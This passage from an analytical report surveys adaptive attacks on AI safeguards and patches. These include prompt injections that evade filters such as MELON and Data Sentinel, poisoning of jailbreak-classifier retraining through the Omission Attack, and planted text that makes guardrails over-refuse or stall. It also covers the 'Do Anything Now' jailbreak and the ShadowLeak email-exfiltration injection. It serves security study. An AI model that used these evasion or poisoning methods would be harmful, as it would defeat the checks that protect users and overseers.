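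The problem for filters was that many successful injections read like ordinary office notices, with no obvious sign of harm or of an attempt to override the user. A filter that sees only the text can't block these without also blocking real ones. The filters already made the system much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks by itself but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. Lowering the filters' thresholds would presumably have made this worse. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

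Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A filter would help a developer facing thousands of people who copy a jailbreak from a forum, even if a determined attacker could get past it.

A defence can fail because of how it selects which prompts to protect. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, first built a defence that applied extra protection only to prompts that a classifier considered risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers therefore dropped the classifier and protected every request.

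Defences based on a secret rely on attackers being unable to avoid a test without knowing what it is. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the key. The attacker found wording that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, so the model could repeat the key and still do what the attacker wanted.

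MELON runs the user's request normally, then runs the model again with a harmless request to summarize the material. It treats any action that occurs in both runs as a sign of injection. The search attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked, by chance finding text that had an effect only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full details of the defence, it wrote instructions that applied only to the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

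### How much it helps to know the defence

The MELON result is one of the few direct measurements of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. This knowledge added 19 percentage points to the success rate of an attack that already worked three times in four. The human contestants had no such knowledge, because the organizers didn't tell them that defences might be present. But they got a good deal of feedback from watching the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

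Even feedback may matter less to an attacker than repeated attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues gave an attacking model ten attempts at each harmful request. In one version of the experiment, it could read the target's replies, and in another it learned only that each attempt had failed. The target was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The layered defence in the table adds safety instructions to every prompt and then has the target check its own answer.

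| Successes out of 100 harmful requests | One benchmark prompt | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered defence | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Reading the replies added 2 successes in one case and 7 in the other, and both differences could be due to chance. Most of the attacker's gain came from trying again. But this control covers only one model, and a more capable attacker might learn more from the replies.

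Attacks on larger models also become more likely to succeed as attempts accumulate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The actual figure for a hundred is much lower, presumably because some situations are far harder to attack than others.

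A static benchmark can also mislead a developer about which defence to choose. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bayoumi and colleagues compared Spotlighting with a simple reminder to the model to behave safely. The benchmark attacks succeeded 7% of the time against Spotlighting and 8% against the reminder. With ten attempts, the rates were 31.3% against Spotlighting and 16.3% against the reminder.

These attackers react to a defence without having to predict how it will change, because it stays the same throughout the experiments by Nasr and colleagues and by Bayoumi and colleagues. A test of anticipation would show attackers a developer's past patches, ask them to write their next attack before the new patch appeared, and then try that attack against the new patch.

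The results give some idea of what such a test might find. Predicting a patch perfectly can't help an attacker get past it more than seeing it would. If persistence is usually enough to get past a patch, foresight can add little except speed, although speed matters when a developer bans accounts after repeated failures. The larger gains from foresight in the two-target game came from provoking the defender into leaving something open, which isn't possible when the defence is fixed.

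The success rates probably overstate the harm that ordinary attackers could do with the same methods, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, and the automated ones received a score for every attempt. Attackers with better methods could exceed these rates. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), finds that most published attacks require no special access beyond the ability to send prompts and read the answers.

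### What a patch gives away

Software companies have long faced attackers who learn from patches. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that a computer could do part of this work. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. If the new version of a program refuses names longer than 100 characters, for example, such names probably cause trouble in the old version. The researchers' method compared the two versions, found the new check and calculated an input that would fail that check. They then ran the input on the old version to see whether it caused a security failure.

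Brumley and colleagues' method for generating exploits from patches worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. Windows Update took about a day to reach 80% of the computers it served. They therefore argued that anyone who had received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit" against everyone who hadn't.

Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that this was overstated, because a fully working exploit takes many steps and the method automated only one of them, in some cases. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "exploit", since Brumley and colleagues counted any input that violated a safety rule, even if it only crashed the program.

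A company that runs its own chatbot can patch it for everyone at once, so attackers can no longer use the old flaw. Users can't read the patch as they can read a program's code, but they can probe the chatbot for a way around it. The more relevant question is therefore whether an attacker who studies a patch can beat the patched system.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* tested this on five programs with flaws that had no published fix. The attacker could read each of the defender's patches, and the defender could read the attacker's exploits. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, and in one of them it demonstrably read a working patch and got round it.

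That case shows that this can happen, but the attacker's 115 wins don't show how often. The defender won a round only if the program still built, worked properly and resisted attack, so a defender that broke the program lost even if the attacker did nothing clever. The researchers examined the patches in detail in only five rounds. In a separate experiment, AI systems averaged a repair score of zero on two of the five programs, and those two programs accounted for 25 of the 115 wins. The attacker may have won many of these rounds because the repairs were bad.

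The same agents also continued from one round to the next, so one early success or mistake could decide several rounds. An attacker could reuse a weakness that the defender had failed to close, and a defender that misunderstood the weakness might go on misunderstanding it.

Another part of the experiment better shows how often a patch leaves a blind spot. After the original exploit stopped working, the researchers tried other exploits on the same version of the program. At least one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18%. In the rest, an untested exploit might still have worked. The tests also overlap, and some involved unfinished repairs.

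The defending agents often overestimated their own patches. In a sample of 12 cases in which an agent reported that it had completely repaired one of these programs, nine repairs scored less than full marks. A developer that relied on such a report could announce a fix too soon.

### Defences that held up

Some newer systems have done much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test a stronger attacker, they had teams of AI agents work on 100 scenarios and share notes and their best attempts. The agents tried to make a model use an irrelevant but harmless tool, so the model couldn't resist simply by recognizing a dangerous action.

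The strongest teams got injections past even the most robust models, and every target became less resistant as the attacking models became more capable. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Deepseek-4.1-Flash, had very little resistance despite scoring high on ordinary benchmarks. Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without the protections that Google can add around them, so a complete product might have resisted better.

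Anthropic has had similar success against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version evaluated the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. Testers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material or having the model disguise its answer. Anthropic responded with a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt, which addresses a whole family of attacks.

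Paid testers found one serious weakness in the latest version of Anthropic's defence in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. None found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that obtained reasonably detailed answers to all eight target questions. The latest version would have refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first, so its resistance to attack didn't come from blocking many more harmless requests.

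Attackers who have to disguise everything to get past such classifiers may also end up with a much less competent assistant. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the older attacks to a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

One weakness is too few for a precise comparison with the earlier version, in which testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average. If the attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paid testers hadn't found any in that version either.

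An attack that fails may just be a poor attack. In the tests reported in *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a training method against prompt injection, an automated attacker made no progress against most of the models and defences because every attempt scored zero, leaving it nothing to improve on. The paper does not count this as robustness. *MINE* (2026) reports a test with a rule-aware attacker that designed an injection to get past the paper's filter. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on short documents and 23.20% on longer ones. This attacker knew everything about the defence but, unlike the contestants, didn't revise its attack after seeing the results.

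The other promising approach limits what a model can do even when an attack fools it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets to keep and had an AI attacker try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model's judgement failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. A simple program that blocked any answer containing the secret text let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

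This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers and the program detected leaks in much the same way, by looking for exact text, and both could have missed a secret given away in disguised form. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. And while matching text can protect a password, it can't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, which could take any form.

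CaMeL, a system for AI agents, decides which actions a task requires before the model reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left it out of their tests because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios, but they note that such designs suit only some tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's intended scope.

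Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test of Progent, which checks each action against fixed rules before allowing it. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get past Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tested only one small model and one handmade attack, and they leave open whether an optimized attack would succeed.

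## Experiments on filters that retrain after each attack

The attackers in those experiments could study a defence but couldn't change it. A filter that retrains on each new attack gives attackers a chance to change it, as network security researchers found in the 2000s when they tried to stop internet worms automatically.

### Worm filters that blocked ordinary traffic

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. A firewall can stop a known worm by blocking any traffic that contains its signature, usually a string of bytes that appears in every copy. Because a worm could spread widely before anyone had analysed it, researchers built systems that wrote signatures automatically. A typical system collected suspicious traffic, looked for recurring strings, and blocked any traffic that contained them.

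Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to turn such a system against the network it protected. In an allergy attack, the attacker behaves like a worm but sends pieces of ordinary requests. The system mistakes those pieces for part of a worm and blocks traffic that contains them, which cuts off legitimate users. This works because many of these systems identified suspicious traffic by its behavior, such as attempts to connect to many addresses, but wrote the signature from its content.

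Chung and Mok's experiments, published in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (2006), used a system called Autograph and targeted requests for three web pages at the University of Texas. Autograph kept a list of strings that it should never block, and Chung and Mok made the attack harder by adding the contents of the targeted requests to that list. They then sent fragments of the requests cut at different points, which didn't match the listed strings. In every configuration where the fragments were long enough for Autograph to use, at least 8 of 10 rounds produced a signature that would block the target, and two attacking computers were enough to do this.

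In these offline tests, Autograph processed recorded attacks without the background traffic of a real network. The signatures mostly affected Internet Explorer users, and Chung and Mok analysed the other systems without testing them.

A defender can check each new signature against a sample of normal traffic and discard it if it blocks any, but an attacker can get around this by targeting traffic that doesn't exist yet. Many news sites put the date in their web addresses, for example, so a signature containing a future date would pass the check today and block pages later. In a follow-up paper, *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) argue that no such check will stop these attacks as long as normal traffic has certain common characteristics. The attacker has to predict both the signature the defender will generate and the check the defender will apply to it.

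One system, Vigilante, did seem safe to Chung and Mok. It replayed each attack and worked out which properties of the input had allowed the worm to take control of the program. An ordinary web request has no such properties, so it can't produce a signature. Jailbreaks are harder to analyze this way. A developer can check whether a prompt produced a harmful answer, but it is much less clear which features of the prompt were responsible.

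### Accurate examples that mislead

An allergy attack gets harmless material into the collection of harmful examples. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed that an attacker can mislead a filter even if every example has the right label. One of their targets was Polygraph, a system they had built.

In one of its modes, Polygraph used the features shared by all known copies of a worm as its signature, and blocked only traffic that contained every one of them. A worm's author can exploit this by adding, say, 400 unnecessary features to every copy, so that the signature requires all 400. Once the signature is in use, the worm leaves one of them out and gets through. After the next copy is captured, Polygraph drops that feature from the signature, and the worm leaves out another. Like the attacker in the two-target game who pretends to value A less, the worm's author gives the defender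 accurate observations that lead to the wrong conclusion.

Newsome and colleagues estimated the damage with a model of an outbreak in which a million computers are vulnerable and the defender monitors 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. A worm that tries addresses at random reaches about 1,000 vulnerable computers for each monitored address it hits. It therefore infects about 0.1% of the remaining uninfected computers for each copy the defender captures, and after s captures the infected share is about 1 − 0.999ˢ. Polygraph needs about five captures without the extra features, by which time the worm has infected 0.5% of the vulnerable computers. With the extra features it needs 400, and the infected share reaches 33%.

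The model assumes that every new signature reaches the whole network instantly, which favors the defender. However, its results are calculated for a hypothetical worm.

To drop features at the right moment, the worm has to detect when a new signature appears, but Newsome and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need to. Each copy includes each of the 400 features with probability p. After the defender captures s copies, about 400pˢ features will have appeared in all of them by chance, and the signature will require every one of those features. A new copy contains them all with probability p raised to the power 400pˢ; otherwise, it evades the signature. If p is 0.995 and the defender has captured 100 copies, the signature requires about 242 unnecessary features and misses about 70% of new copies. Tests with Polygraph and a real exploit matched the formula.

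In the outbreak model, the best version of this random strategy infected 30.5% of the computers, almost as many as the version that watched for new signatures, so observing the defence after release added very little. The attack depends on anticipation. The worm's author has to choose the features and the probability before release, and those choices are useful only if the defender learns the rule the author expects.

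Other filters, including many spam filters, weigh the evidence from each feature instead of requiring them all. Polygraph's version of this method withstood the extra features, but a different choice of features defeated it. If the worm includes features that also occur together in a small share of ordinary traffic, the filter has to block that traffic or miss the worm completely. Newsome and colleagues suggest that a spammer could do the same with phrases from job offers. Some people would then be reluctant to report the message as spam, for fear of losing a real offer.

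A better algorithm might not have solved the problem. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved that, under assumptions such systems commonly make, any pattern-extraction algorithm must make at least a certain number of mistakes. They also found conditions under which the limits are weaker. In more recent work on a related problem, *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) consider a learner that receives correctly labelled examples, some of them chosen by an adversary, and may decline to predict when unsure.

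### How rapid response works

Rapid response applies the same basic idea to jailbreaks, with a language model in place of the search for recurring strings. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose the following procedure:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that got past the filter, for example by reviewing the model's answers after sending them.
2. A language model summarizes the technique and writes many variants of it, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
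3. The developer retrains a safety classifier on the original jailbreak, the variants and a collection of ordinary requests.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it refuses about as many ordinary requests as before.

A benchmark built to test the procedure used six jailbreak methods against three language models, each guarded by a classifier. The classifier trained on one successful example of each method and up to 1,000 variants. Retraining cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same methods by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. An altered version might, for instance, hide a request in Morse code when the classifier had trained on a different cipher.

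The variants accounted for much of the improvement. Across the original and altered attacks, the average success rate was about 12% when the classifier trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% when it trained with the full set of variants. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less, although replacing the weakest model with the strongest still reduced the success rate by about 40%. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules. These worked well against the methods they were written for but, as keyword rules usually do, worked much worse against altered versions.

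These results show that a classifier can generalize from very few examples, but not that it can keep up with people who are trying to beat it. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained classifier and tried again. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this could be partly because those requests came from WildChat, the public collection that also supplied ordinary requests for training.

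They also point out that rapid response suits some risks better than others. The developer may have time to retrain if an attacker needs many conversations to do serious harm, but not if one answer is enough. They warn that attackers who know how a developer responds may be able to design attacks around that response.

According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), by Huang, Chang and colleagues, Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for its more capable models include retraining filters after attacks, and OpenAI has proposed something similar.

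### Poisoning the retraining data

Huang and colleagues studied what an attacker could do by submitting jailbreaks to such a pipeline. The attacker could not alter the ordinary requests in the training data or change any labels. The pipeline would also reject any submission that was not a real jailbreak.

The experiments started with 900 jailbreaks, which a language model expanded into 3,000 training examples. Another 3,000 ordinary requests from WildChat brought the training set to 6,000. The attacker controlled 18 of the 900 jailbreaks, which produced about 60 of the 6,000 examples, or 1%.

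The attack was a prompt injection against the defender's tools. Each poisoned submission included text meant to make the model that wrote variants of the jailbreak produce material chosen by the attacker instead. The pipeline would then label that material as harmful. The rest of the pipeline still treated the submission as a working jailbreak.

To cause false positives, the attacker had the model produce harmless requests that shared some feature, such as format or subject. The retrained classifier, a version of Meta's Llama Guard 4, learned to treat that feature as a sign of a jailbreak. The table shows results with at most 1% of the training set poisoned.

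| Target | Harmless requests blocked | Effect on other harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23% blocked in other formats |
| Requests in JSON, a data format | 100% | 0% to 8% blocked in other formats |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | 0% to 2% blocked in other formats |
| Five academic subjects (average) | 77.8% | 4.7% blocked in other subjects |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% blocked if they mention Claude |

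An unpoisoned classifier blocked almost none of the exam questions used in the first four rows. The results for individual subjects varied a good deal, from 47% for high school biology to 98% for professional law. An attack on harmless requests in general was less effective, blocking between 39% and 50% of them even with 5% of the training set poisoned. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

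Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons an attacker might cause false positives. One is to disrupt a particular group of users, or make a chatbot refuse to discuss a competitor. The other is to provoke complaints, hoping that the developer will respond by making the classifier less strict and so let more real jailbreaks through. An attacker with this second aim is anticipating a series of patches, but the experiments stop after the first retraining.

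A narrow attack is harder to notice, because most users see no change. But some of these attacks weren't very narrow. If a classifier that normally blocked almost nothing began to block 4.7% of ordinary requests, most developers would probably notice before releasing it. Attacks might block fewer untargeted requests in practice, since the tests measured this on other exam questions, which resemble the targets more than ordinary conversation does. When Huang and colleagues targeted programming tasks, the classifier blocked all of them and no general requests.

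Creating a blind spot is harder. The pipeline labels everything the attacker contributes as harmful, so the attacker can't submit a jailbreak labelled as harmless. Huang and colleagues get round this with what they call the Omission Attack. Suppose many ordinary users ask about gardening. If the planted examples look like those users' requests with every reference to gardening removed, references to gardening become a good sign that a request is harmless. A jailbreak that mentions gardening may then get through, even if it uses a technique the classifier was just trained on.

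With 1% of the training set poisoned, the classifier missed 96% of openly harmful requests when they included one such topic. With another topic, which appeared in no more than three of the training conversations, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned classifier. The attack also worked with wording absent from the training data, so the classifier had learned something more general than an exact phrase.

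The topic that hid 87% of openly harmful requests from the classifier hid only 55% of the jailbreaks produced by one common method. In another test, the share of jailbreaks hidden ranged from 0% to 66% depending on the method. The figures for jailbreaks matter more, because a well-trained chatbot would refuse many openly harmful requests even without a classifier. All of these figures measure only whether the classifier missed a request, not how often the chatbot would then have answered it.

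### Why a few submissions have so much influence

Generating variants of each submitted jailbreak doesn't in itself give an attacker an advantage over people who report jailbreaks honestly. If the pipeline turns every submission into three examples, the attacker's share of the jailbreaks stays the same, but the submissions as a whole gain weight relative to the rest of the training data. Rapid response depends on this added weight so that a handful of examples can change what the classifier does, which means a few dishonest reports can change it too.

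The variant-writing step also gives the attacker a way around the check on submissions. The pipeline verifies that each submission is a real jailbreak, but in these experiments it then trained on whatever the language model wrote. Huang and colleagues found that the Omission Attack still worked when they added the same kind of examples directly to the training set, so the classifier's weakness doesn't depend on the variants. An outsider still needs some way to get the examples in, though.

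The danger is probably greatest soon after someone discovers a new technique, when the developer has few examples of it and would be under the most pressure from publicity to retrain quickly. A single jailbreak could produce up to 1,000 training examples in Peng and colleagues' tests, compared with about three per submission in Huang and colleagues' experiments. If that one jailbreak came from an attacker, it could determine everything the classifier learned about the technique. Neither paper tests this case.

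### Screening the submissions

In one of the two defences that Huang and colleagues tested, a language model inspected every submission before the pipeline used it. The model missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions overall and 24.1% of the hardest type to detect, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At the overall rate, an attacker would have to send about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through, and a developer might well notice that many.

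The inspecting model was much worse at cleaning submissions than at detecting poison in them. When it correctly detected poison, it deleted the entire text 35% of the time and left traces of the injection 56% of the time. A developer with hundreds of reports could avoid cleaning them by discarding every suspicious one, though this would also discard 3.8% of the good reports. Discarding a suspicious report would be much harder for a developer who had no other report of a dangerous new technique.

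The other defence replaced the model that wrote the variants with Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. SecAlign ignored the attacker's text, and the false positive rate for professional law fell from 98% to 0%. But the injections were fixed and handwritten, and Huang and colleagues expect better attacks to succeed. Adaptive attackers did beat this defence in tests by Nasr and colleagues, but they could see how well each attempt had worked. Someone submitting jailbreaks to a company usually can't see what its internal tools do with them, and may have to wait for the next version of the classifier to find out.

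A model that resists injection may also write less useful variants. Huang and colleagues think this is likely for models specialized in paraphrasing. The earlier finding that a classifier gains only modestly from a stronger variant-writing model suggests that this loss might be acceptable, but nobody has measured the tradeoff for SecAlign.

It is unclear how closely this pipeline resembles the ones companies use. It follows the published version of rapid response, and Llama Guard is a widely used classifier. But Huang and colleagues wrote the variants with Google's Gemini models because GPT and Claude refused the task, and they didn't attack any company's live system. A company might have people review submissions, limit how many it accepts from one account, or train on far more than 6,000 examples. If the training set were a hundred times larger, the same 18 submissions would supply 0.01%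 of it, and the experiments don't show whether that would be enough for the attack to work. Before publishing, Huang and colleagues disclosed their findings to those they thought the attack might affect and received approval to release the paper.

The attack is nevertheless one of the clearest examples of anticipation in AI security research. A poisoned submission acts as an ordinary jailbreak when the attacker sends it, and the poisoning takes effect only if the developer retrains on it. In the attacks on fixed defences, an attacker could succeed by trying again until something worked. But researchers designed the poisoning attack for an experiment, and it doesn't show that criminals have tried anything similar.

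### Blocking and delaying other people's requests

An attacker can sometimes cause refusals without poisoning a classifier, by exploiting the false positives it already has. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, planted short text in the templates that some programs add to a user's requests. The text looked fairly innocuous to a person but made a safeguard reject whatever the user asked.

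An automated search with full access to Llama Guard 3 found texts of about 30 characters that made the filter block more than 97% of harmless requests. Newer versions of Llama Guard weren't safer. When the text appeared at a random place in the request, the original version blocked 54% of requests and the third version blocked 84%.

Results were much weaker when the attacker could only send requests and read the replies. Text at the end of a request then caused Llama Guard 3 to block 85% of requests, GPT-3.5 to block 53% and GPT-4o to block 16%. When Zhang and colleagues took texts found with full access to Llama Guard 3 and tried them on GPT-4o, it blocked only 0.7% of requests.

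The attacker also has to get the text into a user's requests, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in their software or by offering a free template online. Anyone who can alter a user's software could often just break it, but planted text causes failures that look like ordinary overcautious refusals, so the user may blame the AI company.

Zhang and colleagues tried two existing countermeasures. Both reduced the attack's success but left the safeguards catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones.

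Delay can be as damaging as refusal for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing code. Many agents now have a guardrail, a separate language model that must approve each action before the agent takes it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in web pages and files that made guardrails take far too long to decide.

Earlier attacks of this kind gave a language model a distracting puzzle. Guardrails mostly ignored these puzzles because they judge material rather than follow its instructions, and their output grew by no more than 20%. Zhou and colleagues instead planted text that imitated the structure of a safety analysis. The guardrails treated it as part of their own procedure and worked through it in detail. Text developed on one small open model made the output of eight others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, 13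 to 63 times longer.

The largest delays in tests with complete agents ranged from 18 times the normal duration for an agent controlling a desktop computer to 148 times for a group of agents working together. Typical delays may have been much shorter. But when several agents share a guardrail, one poisoned document can delay all of them, including those that never open it.

A developer who limits the guardrail's output has to decide what the agent does when the guardrail reaches that limit. If the agent goes ahead, an attacker can use a long analysis to get a harmful action approved. If the agent stops, the attacker can block legitimate work. An attacker who can predict the developer's choice can pursue whichever goal it allows, much as the worm in Newsome and colleagues' analysis benefited whether the filter allowed false positives or false negatives. Zhou and colleagues also found that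 more capable guardrail models could take longer, because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

### Guardrails that update themselves

Some recent systems learn from new attacks without human intervention. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one that regularly searches for newly published jailbreak research and datasets, such as every week or month, then summarizes the techniques and adds the examples to its own collection. Because publication alone can lead to a patch, an attacker wouldn't need access to a company's reporting channel and might be able to influence this guardrail by publishing a misleading dataset.

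*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that learns from live traffic. It retrains when it confirms a new kind of jailbreak or a new category of harmful content. The guardrail uses a fairly small language model and has gone through six rounds of retraining in production. An attacker could try to contribute training examples by using the service, but the examples would have to pass the system's checks.

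One of those checks uses the guardrail itself to help select examples for the next round of training. This focuses training on cases that are difficult for the current version, but it could also preserve a mistake. If poisoned data trained the guardrail to classify a certain kind of attack as harmless, the guardrail might then reject the examples that would have corrected it. The design makes this failure possible, but it has not been reported, and six rounds of updates are weak evidence either way unless somebody tried to poison them.

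*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) explicitly considers poisoning in a simpler kind of update. Its guardrails are small classifiers that read the internal workings of a language model. When the developer updates the language model, the classifier's scores can shift, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable. Some methods choose a new threshold from recent traffic, and an attacker can influence that choice by sending some of the traffic.

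In a hypothetical example, a developer sets the threshold so that the classifier blocks the 1% of recent requests with the highest scores. An attacker who knows this sends enough extremely suspicious requests to make up that 1%. The threshold then rises above the scores of almost all other users' requests, including their jailbreaks, so the filter lets them through.

The paper's threat model includes people who control part of the traffic used for this purpose and insiders who can alter the stored data. It excludes attackers who adapt to the defence, including any who know the secret prompts the developer uses to test the guardrail. An attacker who anticipates the developer's checks would be harder to stop than those the paper considers.

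Careful release procedures could catch some poisoned updates. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform that runs a new version of a guardrail alongside the current one before relying on it. If the new version causes trouble after release, the developer can switch back immediately. Running both versions on the same traffic would probably reveal a classifier that had begun to block every multiple-choice question. It would be much less likely to reveal a blind spot created by the Omission Attack, because the new version would look normal until somebody sent a jailbreak containing the targeted topic.

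## Attack, patch and renewed attack in deployed systems

Most of what outsiders know about attacks on deployed AI systems concerns a simpler cycle than poisoning. Someone finds an attack, the developer patches it, and someone finds a way around the patch. The dates of attacks and patches matter because an attacker whose attack appears after a patch may only be reacting to the patch rather than anticipating it.

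### "Do Anything Now"

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began sharing prompts that told the chatbot to play a character with no rules. The best known character was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". CNAS classifies DAN as a universal jailbreak.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites up to December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. Most of the people involved seem to have been amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks posted only one. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days. The busiest shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models such as GPT-4.

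Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups lasted 42 days on average. The original DAN group lasted from 8 January to 11 October 2023. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's patches may have ended it.

To see what those patches did, the researchers tried 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked 390 questions that broke OpenAI's usage policy, with and without the prompts. The model answered many of the questions even without the prompts, partly because the policy also covered matters such as legal and financial advice.

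| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak (average) | Answered with the best jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Many of these prompts were already public by the spring of 2023, yet the June version resisted them hardly any better than the March one. By the November version, 39 of the 55 worked less than 10% of the time. That version still answered forbidden questions as often as before when they were asked directly, so OpenAI seems to have added something that recognized the prompts rather than made the model stricter about forbidden subjects. When the researchers combined the blocked prompts with harmless questions, the model refused even to add one and one. This overcorrection does little harm, since few people use jailbreak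 prompts to ask harmless questions.

A patch that recognizes particular wording does not block the same attack worded differently. Automatic rewording raised the prompts' average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best prompt's rate rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Finding a version that did better than the original took fewer than ten attempts on average.

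Less popular jailbreaks also lost less of their effectiveness. The researchers tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups, which had worked slightly less often than the popular ones in March (64% against 69%). In November they worked slightly more often than the popular ones (16% against 10%), and three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time. This would fit OpenAI having built its patch from the jailbreaks it saw most, but the difference is small and OpenAI never described the patch.

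These figures come from fixed versions of the model that programmers could use directly. The ChatGPT website may have had other filters. The test also doesn't measure how well newly written jailbreaks worked in November, since most of the prompts were older than the model.

The rewording was a reaction, because the researchers already had the new model. Better evidence of anticipation comes from Discord, a chat service whose groups people join by invitation. To avoid detection, some users there asked others not to copy jailbreaks to public platforms. One group of prompts took 109 days to move from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Prompts generally reached websites about 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord.

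Asking for secrecy makes little sense unless you expect publicity to bring a patch, or perhaps a ban, so these users seem to have anticipated that OpenAI would respond. But nothing suggests that they predicted what the response would block or wrote prompts to suit it.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In 2025, the security company Radware found that a planted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool leak private data from a user's Gmail account. Radware named this prompt injection ShadowLeak and reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, according to Paganini's *ShadowLeak*. Radware (2025) announced the discovery on 18 September. Its researchers said they had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk*, 2025).

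Eight days after the announcement, Radware reported a new attack, ZombieAgent, that still sent private data to the attacker without breaking OpenAI's rule against building or altering web addresses.

OpenAI had also tried to separate ChatGPT's memory, which stores notes from past conversations, from its access to outside accounts such as email. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that this separation worked in only one direction. Radware could make the leak continue in later conversations by using the two features in the other order.

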